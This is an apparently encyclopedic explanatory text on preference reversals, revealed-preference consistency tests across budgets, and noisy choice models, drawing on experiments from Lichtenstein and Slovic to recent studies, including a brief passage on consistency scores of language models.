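To price a bet, the player named the smallest number of chips she would sell it for, and the dealer spun the wheel to generate an offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she played it. Naming an inflated price could not raise the offer, and it could make her miss one she would have gladly accepted.

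Players chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 per cent priced the long shot higher.

The other favourable pairs gave similar results. Across all ten, players chose the safe bet 229 times and then priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases (81 per cent). They chose the long shot 255 times and priced it higher in 230 cases (90 per cent). So a player's choice was little help in predicting which bet she would price higher.

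Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether players had set high prices on long shots just because they enjoyed gambling and didn't want to sell them. They used ten pairs of unfavourable bets, made by swapping wins and losses, which players would normally pay to get rid of. Players chose the bet with the larger possible loss 112 times. In 85 of those cases they then offered more to escape it than to escape the other bet, which someone who wanted to keep playing would not do. This evidence is somewhat weaker because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to drop 182 of the 530 pairs of prices, mostly where a player had treated one bet as good and the other as bad.

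The stakes were also small. Players could choose chips worth up to $5, but nobody chose one above 25 cents, and most games used five-cent chips. The researchers had designed the bets to make choices and prices conflict, so 81 per cent is not an estimate of how often the two conflict in everyday life.

### An attempt to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott thought that preference reversal, if it held up, suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort" lay behind even simple choices. They wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that their experiments aimed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics.

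Grether and Plott drew up thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts that would make preference reversals irrelevant to economics. One was that the earlier experimenters had been psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly, so Grether and Plott had economists run the sessions. They also added special payments to motivate participants, let them say they were indifferent, and checked whether participants were setting prices as a bargaining tactic. The reversals remained, which surprised Grether and Plott.

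Other economists raised the stakes. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel increased the face value of the prizes and made one bet in each pair worth more on average, and still found many reversals. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of the participant and increased the possible losses. He found a somewhat lower rate of reversals than Grether and Plott did, but conceded that the effect was persistent.

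### Cycles or wrong prices

Suppose a player chooses the safe bet over the long shot, then prices the safe bet at 10 chips and the long shot at 15. If procedure invariance holds, her price for a bet is the number of chips that she would find exactly as good as the bet if she had to choose between them. She therefore finds 10 chips as good as the safe bet, and 15 chips as good as the long shot. Write ~ for "as good as" and ≻ for "better than". Her answers, together with the assumption that she prefers more chips to fewer, give

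10 chips ~ safe bet ≻ long shot ~ 15 chips ≻ 10 chips.

This is a cycle. If her preferences were transitive, she would have to prefer 10 chips to 10 chips. So her preferences are intransitive, or at least one of her prices differs from the sum she would find as good as the bet, or both.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, told these apart by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. When the sum lay between the two prices a person had given the bets, such as 12 chips for the player above, her choices showed what had gone wrong.

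| Further choices | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Long shot over 12 chips, 12 chips over safe bet | Intransitive preferences |
| 12 chips over both bets | Long shot overpriced |
| Both bets over 12 chips | Safe bet underpriced |
| Safe bet over 12 chips, 12 chips over long shot | Both bets mispriced |

In the first row, her choices agree with both prices but form a cycle, because she has already chosen the safe bet over the long shot. In the second row, she asks for 15 chips to give up the long shot but would rather have 12 chips than play it.

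People reversed their preferences at the usual rate, between 40 and 50 per cent. Only 10 per cent of the reversals were intransitive, compared with the quarter expected if people had tossed a coin for each of the two further choices. The other 90 per cent violated procedure invariance, and overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals. So people's choices were fairly consistent with one another but not with the prices they gave.

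"Overpriced" means only that the price is higher than the person's choices would imply. The same result could equally be described as her undervaluing long shots when choosing, so it doesn't show that the choices were right and the prices wrong. Tversky and colleagues did not claim that choices show what people truly prefer.

The prices are also choices, so a defender of the choice-based view cannot dismiss them as mere talk. A player who names a price of 15 chips for a bet commits herself to taking any offer of 15 or more and refusing anything lower. She is making a series of choices between the bet and cash, with real chips at stake. If preferences are patterns in choice, the pattern should include these choices along with her others, and then no single ordering fits all of them.

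Some economists tried to keep transitivity by giving up other axioms about gambles, such as independence. Tversky and colleagues argue that this does not adequately explain the reversals, and they found similar reversals in choices that involve no gambling. Participants chose a payment of $1,600 in a year and a half over one of $2,500 in five years 74 per cent of the time. But when asked how much cash they would want now to give up each payment, they named a larger amount for the later one 75 per cent of the time. More than half of the answers were reversals, again mostly because people overpriced the option with the larger sum.

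### Why the answers differ

Tversky and colleagues favour an explanation called compatibility, in which a feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize weighs more heavily when someone names a price than when she chooses. People have to translate a probability into dollars first, which takes effort and may reduce its influence.

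Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this idea by replacing money with prizes like a week's cinema pass or dinner for two at a good restaurant, and the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. Schkade and Johnson recorded what people looked at on a screen. Those who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while the others showed little difference.

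Compatibility between prices and money prizes cannot account for the 24 per cent that remained, but the way people choose may be part of the explanation. In an earlier study, Slovic asked people to adjust pairs of options until the two were equally good, for instance two typists who differed in speed and accuracy. When the same people later chose between the matched options, they tended to take whichever was better on the more important feature rather than pick at random.

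Tversky, Sattath and Slovic called this the prominence effect and demonstrated it with two road safety programmes. Programme X saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When respondents were given all the figures, 67 per cent chose X.

Other groups saw the same table with one figure missing and had to fill it in so that the two programmes would be equally attractive. If the missing figure was the cost of X, which was $55 million in the full table, a person might write $40 million. That person considers X at $40 million as good as Y, so X at $55 million must be worse than Y. The researchers inferred each person's choice in this way, and only 4 per cent favoured X. A transport ministry consulting the public would therefore get opposite advice depending on which form it sent out.

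The researchers suggest that choosing prompts people to look for a reason, and "it saves more lives" is an easy one to give. To fill in a blank, people have to decide how much money a life saved is worth. Naming a price for a gamble also means filling in a blank, so prominence may partly explain the casino reversals, with the chance of winning as the feature that dominates choice.

The two explanations can work together. When Irwin and colleagues asked people about cleaner air and a better computer, 41 per cent chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. They may have chosen the air because it seemed nobler, and priced the computer higher because computers have familiar prices.

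Even careful people can give inconsistent answers. If someone has never settled how many dollars a life saved is worth, the form of the question partly determines the trade-off she makes, as the constructed-preference view would lead us to expect. But someone with a definite trade-off could also give biased answers to one form or both. The problem would then be in the methods of asking, and a better method might recover her ordering.

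### What has held up

The basic reversal between choosing and pricing has replicated well. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found it again and also found that choices that were part of a reversal took significantly longer than others. They attribute this to a combination of overpricing and imprecise evaluations of the bets. If people take longest over options that seem nearly equal, reversals should occur mainly where a small shift in weight would change the answer. Measuring how much of a person's variation is noise is a separate task that requires repeated choices by one method.

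The evidence for related effects is more mixed. One such effect is that people can judge options differently when they see them separately rather than side by side. A small cup heaped with ice cream can look generous, and a half-empty large cup can look stingy even if it holds more, but the difference in amount is obvious when the cups are side by side. Hsee reported in 1998 that when people see options separately, they sometimes rate the one with less more highly. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025), a talk at a psychology conference, reports a replication with 403 people. The table shows how much more highly people rated the option with less, in standard deviations.

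| Study | Original effect | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

The replication found weaker support for the unsurprising part of Hsee's claim, that people who see both options rate the larger one higher. Without that result, the two methods don't produce opposite rankings. And people who see only one cup may be comparing it with other cups of its size, so their ratings need not conflict with a preference for more ice cream.

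Another effect has been harder to reproduce. Eldar Shafir argued in 1993 that people give more weight to an option's good points when asked which to choose and to its bad points when asked which to reject, a form of compatibility. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, respond to a study by Chandrashekar and colleagues that used the original descriptions and failed to reproduce some of the results. A feature that counted as a good point in 1993 may no longer count as one, so reusing the old descriptions does not quite repeat the experiment. Still, an effect that depends this much on wording is a weak basis for claims about preferences in general.

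Lichtenstein and Slovic's first explanation is also in doubt. They thought people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. If people stop adjusting too soon, hurrying them should keep their answers closer to the starting number. Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants. These studies dealt with estimates, not prices for gambles, so they are only indirect evidence against the explanation. The casino results do not depend on which explanation is right.

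### Learning to be consistent

Plott, whose experiment with Grether had failed to remove reversals, later proposed in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people have coherent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. According to this discovered preference hypothesis, people are prone to all kinds of bias in unfamiliar tasks, such as pricing a gamble with a one-in-six chance of winning 79 chips, but the biases fade as they gain experience and learn the consequences of their mistakes.

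Chu and Chu (1990) used a money pump on people whose choices and prices conflicted. These people quickly stopped reversing their preferences and stayed consistent when given new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren later found that the effect carried over to imaginary lotteries whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. The training worked mainly by lowering people's prices for long shots, and Tversky and colleagues had already traced most of the discrepancy to those prices.

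Ordinary markets do not put people through money pumps like this. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, remark that a transparent money pump outside the laboratory is usually a confidence trick. Another effect of the training complicates Plott's account. Trained participants gave lower prices for long shots even when there was no other bet to be consistent with, and Cherry and Shogren found similar effects from describing the money pump without taking anyone's money. Participants might have discovered what long shots were worth to them, or they might have learned a rule of thumb that high prices for long shots get you into trouble.

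*The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) reports evidence from a second-price auction, a setting closer to a market. Each participant stated the lowest price she would accept for a bet, and whoever stated the lowest sold at the second-lowest price. Reversals appeared in the first round, whether or not money was at stake. After five rounds, prices generally agreed with choices, and reversals were no more common in the predicted direction than in the other. When people instead priced bets individually, by a method like the dealer's at the Four Queens, the first-round results were similar to the auction's but the fifth-round results did not match, so repetition alone does not explain the change.

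The auction also publishes a price. Other people's prices should not affect what a bet is worth to the person holding it, yet in Cox and Grether's auctions, people who had seen higher market prices went on to ask for more. Loomes and colleagues call this shaping, and show how it could make reversals disappear without anyone discovering anything about their own preferences. The published price is the second-lowest, so people who move towards it lower their own. They can lower it further for a long shot, because the large prize makes a wide range of prices seem reasonable. The long shot's price therefore falls more than the safe bet's, and fewer people end up pricing the long shot higher.

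An experiment with coffee mugs helps separate discovery from shaping. If repeated trading helps people find a value they already had, they should arrive at the same value whatever rule sets the market price. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler ran auctions with ten people in each. When the second-highest bid set the price, buyers' bids rose from round to round, and sellers' asking prices fell in the corresponding auctions. When the ninth-ranked offer set the price, bids fell and asking prices rose. People moved towards whatever price they saw. But List and Shogren found only a small shaping effect in auctions for sandwiches that might carry germs, and none when participants knew more about what they were buying.

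Loomes and colleagues tried to remove the downward pull by setting the price at the median of the offers. They divided 175 students into small trading groups, which bought and sold two bets over six rounds each. The long shot gave a 19 per cent chance of £18, and the safe bet an 81 per cent chance of £4. Students arrived at every price through a series of yes-or-no choices on a computer, answering questions such as "Would you pay £6?" rather than naming a price outright. At the end, each student chose between the two bets. The table shows how many students made a choice that conflicted with their prices.

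| Prices taken from | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals did not fall. The two kinds became somewhat more equal when students were selling, but hardly anything changed when they were buying. Another well-known anomaly, that people usually ask more for a thing than they would pay for it, did shrink in the same sessions. By the sixth round, the gap in market prices was no longer statistically significant. So the students were learning something from the market, but what they learned did not bring their prices into line with their choices.

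Plott's hypothesis could still be true despite this, because traders in a market have a reason to correct only the mistakes that lose them money. Suppose a student would be content with £3 for a bet but asks £5, while the market price is £2. She does not sell, but she would not have wanted to sell at £2 anyway, so she loses nothing by asking too much and has no reason to change. Even after many rounds, only traders whose offers are near the market price have had much reason to correct them. Loomes and colleagues looked at market prices for this reason, but there were too few reversals at that level for a useful test. Market prices might therefore come to reflect settled preferences while most individual traders' answers still do not, in which case the prices would be little help in working out what a particular trader prefers.

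Results for experienced traders are similarly mixed. List found that the people who had traded sports cards most had the smallest gap between their buying and selling prices. But he also found that professional card dealers made "more is less" valuations, similar to those Hsee found when people saw one option at a time.

A further test is to give people a number unrelated to the goods, such as digits from an identity card, before they say what they would pay. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in 2003 that such arbitrary numbers influence people's valuations, and continue to do so when people trade repeatedly. Someone who starts from a high number can then have stable, orderly prices that would have been lower had she started from a low one. A researcher who questioned her only after the trading would find her answers consistent and could not tell from them that they depended on the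 number.

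## How consistent choices are across budgets

Even if a person answers differently when asked in two different ways, her answers to one way of asking might still fit a single ordering. To test this, economists keep the question the same and have her choose from many budgets with different prices. They then check her choices using the generalized axiom of revealed preference and Afriat's efficiency index.

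### Adults, children and shoppers

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account by clicking on a line on a graph. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of its two accounts at random and paid her 25 cents for each point there. She could play safe by putting equal amounts in both accounts, or gamble by putting more in the one with the better exchange rate.

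The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a person's contradictions. Just under 23 per cent of participants never contradicted themselves. People under 35 averaged 0.920, and those aged 65 or over averaged 0.843. Participants with more education or higher incomes also scored somewhat higher.

Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth. When the person who managed a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth than others with similar income, education and family circumstances. Their main estimate used only 517 households and was fairly imprecise, but it hardly changed when they accounted for past income or attitudes to risk. They concluded that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions, and that this ability also matters outside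 the experiment.

Children can do well on such tests. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) reported on 31 second-graders (aged about 7), 42 sixth-graders (about 11) and 55 economics undergraduates in Oregon. Each participant received 11 pages that each listed three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice, and circled the combination they liked best on each page. They could change their minds later, and they took home what they had circled on one of the pages. Among second-graders, 26 per cent avoided all contradictions, compared with 62 per cent of sixth-graders, almost the same share as among the undergraduates. Sixth-graders who were better at maths were not significantly more consistent.

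*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares experimental choices with real shopping by the same people. In the experiment, 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China did a version of the Dutch task with 22 budgets. The researchers also had 24 months of these customers' shopping records, and treated each month's meat and vegetable purchases as a choice from a budget.

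| People | Task | Budgets | Average efficiency index | No contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults | Two accounts | 25 | 0.881 | 22.8% |
| 7-year-olds | Snacks | 11 | 0.93 | 26% |
| 11-year-olds | Snacks | 11 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | Snacks | 11 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Chinese shoppers | Two accounts | 22 | 0.941 | 28.2% |
| The same shoppers | Meat and vegetables | 24 | 0.946 | 15.5% |

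The 7-year-olds scored higher than the Dutch adults, probably mainly because the tasks differed. The children picked familiar snacks from short lists, while the adults had to read a graph and think about risk.

### Budgets that catch nobody out

A high consistency score is impressive only if the budgets could easily have produced a low one. Ruth and Omar, the two fruit shoppers, each had 10 euros a week, first at prices of 1 and 2 euros and then at prices of 2 and 1. Suppose someone picks a random point on each of these two budget lines. She contradicts herself only if she could have afforded each basket in the other week. A third of each line meets that condition, so she contradicts herself one time in nine and gets a perfect score the other eight times.

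Some pairs of budgets cannot reveal a contradiction in anyone's choices. If Ruth had 10 euros in the first week and spent 20 in the second, at the same prices, she could not have afforded her second basket in the first week, whatever was in it, so her two choices could not contradict each other. Household surveys often have nearly the same problem, because people's total spending changes a lot while relative prices hardly move. The share of people who contradict themselves therefore depends heavily on the test. Harbaugh and colleagues mention one experiment in which 9 per cent of 142 students did so when dividing money with another person over eight budgets, and another in which 24 of 42 did so when choosing among eight goods over ten budgets.

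In *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (1987), the economist Stephen Bronars proposed comparing real people with simulated ones who choose at random from the same budgets. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 such choosers. All of them violated the axiom, and their average index was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5 per cent of the simulated choosers, so luck cannot explain the Dutch results.

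But choosing evenly along a budget line is an unrealistic model of random choice, and an easy benchmark to beat. Harbaugh and colleagues also ran a simulation that drew each choice at random from those their participants had made from the same budget. This raised the random choosers' average from 0.648 to 0.749, even though the simulated people still had no preferences of their own.

In *Are consumers rational?* (2021), Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues assume that a shopper chooses at random unless her record shows otherwise. They keep her budgets fixed and shuffle her spending shares among them, so that January's split between meat and vegetables might be paired with June's prices. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled records score higher for consistency than the real one, they count her as an approximate utility maximiser.

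Chen and colleagues applied this test to their experimental and supermarket data. In the experiment, 77 per cent of participants passed. Only 23 per cent of the same people passed on their supermarket purchases, although the average efficiency index was almost identical. An index of about 0.94 was good evidence against random choice in the experiment but weak evidence in the supermarket data.

Someone can fail the shuffle test without shopping at random. A woman who spends nearly the same share of her budget on meat every month will score well however her months are shuffled, so her real record cannot score much better than the shuffled ones. The supermarket budgets also depend partly on how the researchers calculated prices. They used the average price per kilo of whatever meat a customer bought that month as the price of meat, so a switch from cheap pork to good beef looks like a rise in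 the price of meat.

### One large contradiction or many small ones

The efficiency index can make a participant who makes one large mistake look much less consistent than one who makes many small ones. Suppose a participant's first 24 choices fit a utility function perfectly, but she then clicks in the wrong place. Her index falls to 0.7, even though ignoring that one choice would make the rest consistent. Another participant contradicts himself in almost every round, but never by more than 2 per cent, and scores at least 0.98.

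Houtman and Maks proposed an index in 1985 that instead counts the choices in the largest set of a person's choices that satisfies the axiom. For the woman who slipped, that would be 24 out of 25. The average among the Dutch participants was 22.4, so leaving out two or three choices was typically enough to make the rest consistent. The drawback is that a choice may have to be left out even if the contradiction it causes is tiny.

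In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum measure instead how much money an imaginary trader could extract from the shopper. For a cycle of purchases x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, in which she chose each bundle over the next and the last over the first, the money-pump index is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] ÷ [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ].

The numerator is the trader's profit and the denominator is what the shopper spent. In each of the two weeks, Ruth could have bought the other week's basket for 2 euros less than she paid, so the profit is 4 euros out of the 20 she spent, or 20 per cent.

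Lena also has 10 euros a week. In the first week apples and pears both cost 1 euro a kilo, and she buys ten kilos of apples. In the second week apples cost 50 cents a kilo and pears 1.50 euros, and she buys 3.5 kilos of apples and 5.5 of pears. A trader could buy ten kilos of apples at the second week's prices for 5 euros and sell them to her at the first week's prices for 10. He could also buy her second basket at the first week's prices for 9 euros and sell it to her at the second week's prices for 10. His total profit is 6 of the 20 euros she spends, so her money-pump index is 30 per cent.

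Lena is less consistent than Ruth by this measure but more consistent by the efficiency index, which is 0.9 for her and 0.8 for Ruth. The efficiency index depends on the smallest budget cut that breaks the cycle. Cutting Lena's budgets by just over a tenth is enough, because she could then no longer afford her second basket in the first week. The index ignores the 5 euros she could have saved in the other week. Echenique and colleagues give a more extreme example with three purchases, where the efficiency index is exactly 1 but the trader takes nearly everything the shopper spends.

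Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the grocery records of 494 households in an American city over two years. Of these, 396 contradicted themselves at least once, but the index was typically only about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month. As in the Netherlands, poorer, older and less educated households had more severe contradictions. They could not reject the hypothesis that all the households were consistent and that errors in the recorded prices had produced the contradictions. But their test rejects that hypothesis less often than it should, so the result supports it only mildly.

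*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues) shows that averaging the money-pump index over all contradictory cycles of purchases is impractical for large data sets. A household's purchases over 26 periods could form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles. Chen and colleagues averaged only over cycles of two purchases. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of money pump, which correspond to two notions of utility maximisation.

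In practice, the choice of index often makes little difference. Chen and colleagues calculated four indices for each person, and the average correlation between them was about 0.8. But Dembo shows that three of the most common indices, including Afriat's, lack basic statistical properties that an estimate of how far someone is from rational choice should have.

### Whether a score belongs to the person

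If consistency is an ability, as the link with wealth suggests, someone who scores well today should also score well next month and on a different task. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* by having people divide imaginary money between themselves and their best friend. The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By the standard they used, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

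In Nitsch and colleagues' main experiment, 148 people did the task twice in one session on each of three screen designs. The reliability of the efficiency index was between 0.43 and 0.52 with the same design and about 0.4 across designs. For the 97 people who came back five months later, the reliability over that gap was 0.51. Nitsch and colleagues also split the Dutch participants' 25 choices in two and compared the halves, which gave a reliability of 0.50.

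They think the main reason is that people differ too little. Most participants scored high, so small fluctuations could easily change their ranking. The average score for everyone predicted a person's next score better than her own previous score did. The results therefore support describing people in general as nearly consistent, but the scores are a poor way to pick out the consistent individuals. These fluctuations do not refute the link with wealth, because random variation in a score normally makes such a link look weaker than it is.

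Chen and colleagues found no correlation between their shoppers' scores in the experiment and in the supermarket on any of the four indices, which is harder to reconcile with the idea of a general ability. Shoppers who passed the shuffle test in the experiment were also no more likely than other shoppers to pass it on their groceries.

In another group of 302 customers, Chen and colleagues compared consistency scores across three experimental tasks: dividing money between two risky accounts, sharing money with a stranger, and spending a voucher on ham and tomatoes. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41, so customers who were more consistent in one task tended to be somewhat more consistent in the others, which used similar screens.

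In the supermarket, even scores for the same two goods in different two-year periods had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19. A measure that predicts itself so badly is unlikely to predict anything else, so the missing link with the experiment may be partly a fault of the supermarket scores. Still, these results make it hard to treat one score from one experiment as a measure of how sensibly a person chooses in general. Perhaps the Dutch scores reflect something narrower, such as being comfortable with numbers and graphs, that also helps people look after their money. (A short intelligence test did not significantly predict the efficiency index in the Chinese experiment, so this is no more than a guess.)

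### Passing without a preference

Suppose a man always spends half his money on apples and half on pears, because his father did. With 10 euros, and apples at 1 euro a kilo and pears at 2, he buys five kilos of apples and two and a half of pears. Someone trying to maximize the product of the two quantities would buy the same basket as he does, at these or any other prices and income. His efficiency index is therefore 1 on every set of budgets, even if he has never compared two baskets.

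Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their snack test on graduate students and faculty in economics, who recognised it and worried about embarrassing themselves. Most chose a combination at the end of each list and explained afterwards that they knew this would satisfy the axiom, which mattered more to them than getting the snacks they preferred. The researchers instead tested undergraduates who had not yet learned about revealed preference.

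Choices can even be perfectly consistent and still serve the chooser badly. Someone in the Dutch experiment who put everything in the blue account every time would have an index of 1. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever the red one offered more points, putting everything there would have been a better gamble. Only 29 of the 1,182 participants almost always put everything in the same account.

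Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the colours swapped, to catch less extreme cases. Someone who cares only about money and the chances of getting it should be indifferent to the swap, so her 50 real and mirrored choices should fit one utility function. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733 when the mirror images were included. Many people whose choices were fairly consistent were therefore treating the two accounts in ways that are hard to justify by any attitude to risk.

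Chen and colleagues checked whether participants followed another rule, which was to choose an option near the middle of the list when the two prices were similar. About a quarter did so in the risk task. Of these, 45 per cent also did so when sharing money with a stranger, compared with 20 per cent of the other participants. The researchers suspect that some behaviour carried over between the tasks because of such habits, rather than because people's attitudes to risk and to strangers are linked.

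Market demand is even weaker evidence of preferences. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that market demand for a good can fall when its price rises even if consumers are irrational. According to Peck (2004), Becker considered two kinds of irrational consumer: those who try to keep buying what they bought before and those who choose at random.

Suppose each consumer has income I and spends a random share α of it on apples at price p, buying αI/p kilos. If all shares from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average share is ½ and average purchases are I/(2p). With 10 euros each, consumers buy an average of five kilos when the price is 1 euro per kilo and two and a half when it is 2. Peck (2006) points out that a single utility maximiser would produce exactly this average demand, and that it satisfies the weak axiom. The man who copies his father also buys this amount. An economist with only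 market totals could not tell a crowd of random choosers from a crowd of people like him, or from a crowd who really do want to maximise the product of the quantities they buy.

Experiments that record each person's choices separately detect random choice better than aggregate data, in which random choosers' contradictions can average out. The Dutch data rule out choosing evenly at random for most participants, but they do not distinguish people who weighed up the options from people who followed a rule that produces consistent choices.

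The same problem arises with language models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models' efficiency scores with those of people and random choosers. Llama and Qwen scored roughly in the human range, and the other two scored higher. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies the same index to models, warns that a score of 1 does not guarantee that the choices satisfy the axiom. The index can miss a contradiction when a rejected option cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

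These scores depend on how researchers set up the test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coherence about economic content from indifference to features that should not matter. It finds that models behave like textbook rational agents on the first, and that their results on the second are clearly different. A model trained on economics textbooks may also pass for the same reason as the economists choosing snacks, who knew what a consistent record looks like.

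On the choice-based view, a model whose choices reliably fit a utility function has a preference in the economist's sense, and so does the man who copies his father. On the mental-state view, even a perfect consistency score doesn't show whether either of them has a preference.

Economists don't need to settle it for many purposes either. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), which tests people's daily purchases, notes that consistent consumers don't consciously maximise anything but choose as if they did. An economist predicting how a tax on pears will change the man's shopping can get the right answer from the product formula, whatever his reason for splitting the money equally, as long as he keeps doing so.

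The forecast is less reliable when something other than prices and income changes. For example, a utility function may fit all the choices of a participant who always picks the middle option on the screen. But if the experimenter removes a few options from the top of the list, a different option will be in the middle and she will pick that one, even if her old option is still there.

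## Whether changing choices are errors

A shopper who contradicts herself across two budgets may have made a mistake once. A more direct way to look for mistakes is to offer someone the same menu twice. People often choose differently the second time, even though they have learned nothing new about the options. On the noisy-preference view, these changes are errors.

### Hearing tones and choosing gambles

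The best argument for this view is an analogy with the senses. When people judge which of two tones is louder, they make fewer mistakes the more the tones differ in loudness. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, call this kind of regularity perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. They add that something similar happens when no answer is objectively right, such as in choices between colours or gambles. We would expect this if each option had a fixed value for a person and she perceived it with some error, because the error would change her choice only when two values were close.

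Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes an early experiment on gambles at Harvard in 1949. The statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, a psychology student, had ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen accept or refuse small bets on poker dice many times. A player who accepted won a stated sum if his dice beat the hand on a card and lost 5 cents otherwise. Mosteller and Nogee counted him as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time.

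Mosteller and Nogee measured utility by treating a player who accepted a bet half the time as indifferent between accepting and refusing it. Suppose refusing has a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents has a utility of −1. If a player with a one-in-three chance of winning accepts half the time when the prize is 12 cents, then ⅓ × u(12 cents) − ⅔ = 0, so 12 cents has a utility of 2 for him. They then checked these utilities against bets they had not used to measure them. Players did not always choose the option with the higher utility, but they chose it more often the larger the difference was. Colin Camerer in 1989, and John Hey and Chris Orme in 1994, also found that people often gave different answers when the same question was repeated.

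A random utility model turns the analogy into a formula. On any one occasion, an option's value is its fixed utility u plus a random term ε, and the person chooses A over B if u(A) + ε(A) is greater than u(B) + ε(B). In the logit version, the difference between the two random terms follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

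Rearranging the formula gives the utility gap as ln(P ÷ (1 − P)). If someone chooses A 70 per cent of the time, the gap is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. The last column of the table shows how often that person would give different answers on two occasions.

| Utility of A minus utility of B | Chooses A | Switches between two occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 42% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 18% |
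| 4.60 | 99% | 2% |

If she also chooses B over C 70 per cent of the time, the gap between A and C is about 1.69, so she should choose A over C about 84 per cent of the time. Luce's rule gives the same prediction if each option's value is e^u.

The gaps are measured in units of noise. If her choices were twice as noisy, it would take a gap of 1.69 to produce the same 70 per cent. The gaps also depend on the assumed distribution of the noise, which choices alone cannot confirm.

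An experimenter can check judgments of loudness against a sound meter, but an "error" in choosing between gambles is a departure from utilities inferred from the same person's choices. On the choice-based view, the minority of choices need not be errors, because we can define preferring A as choosing it more than half the time, which leaves room for occasional choices of B. The mental-state view allows for real errors, such as a slip of the hand, but a passing change of mood would leave the same record of choices. Someone who constructs her preference from whatever considerations come to mind would also choose more consistently when nearly all of them favour one option. The analogy with loudness therefore shows that the noisy-preference view is workable, but not that the other views are wrong.

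Noise changes what counts as evidence against a stable preference ordering. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that someone with stable preferences can favour the safe bet at different rates when choosing between bets and when pricing them, as long as both rates are above one half or both are below it.

### Tversky's five gambles

If someone has a stable ordering and noise favours neither option in a pair, then a person who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should choose A over C at least half the time. Psychologists call this weak stochastic transitivity. Isolated slips cannot explain a clear violation, because the condition concerns what a person does most of the time.

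Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce violations. He used five gambles, each with one prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number, but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles therefore looked nearly the same in their chances of winning but visibly different in their prizes. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances looked alike, and the better chance when the chances clearly differed. Such a person would choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

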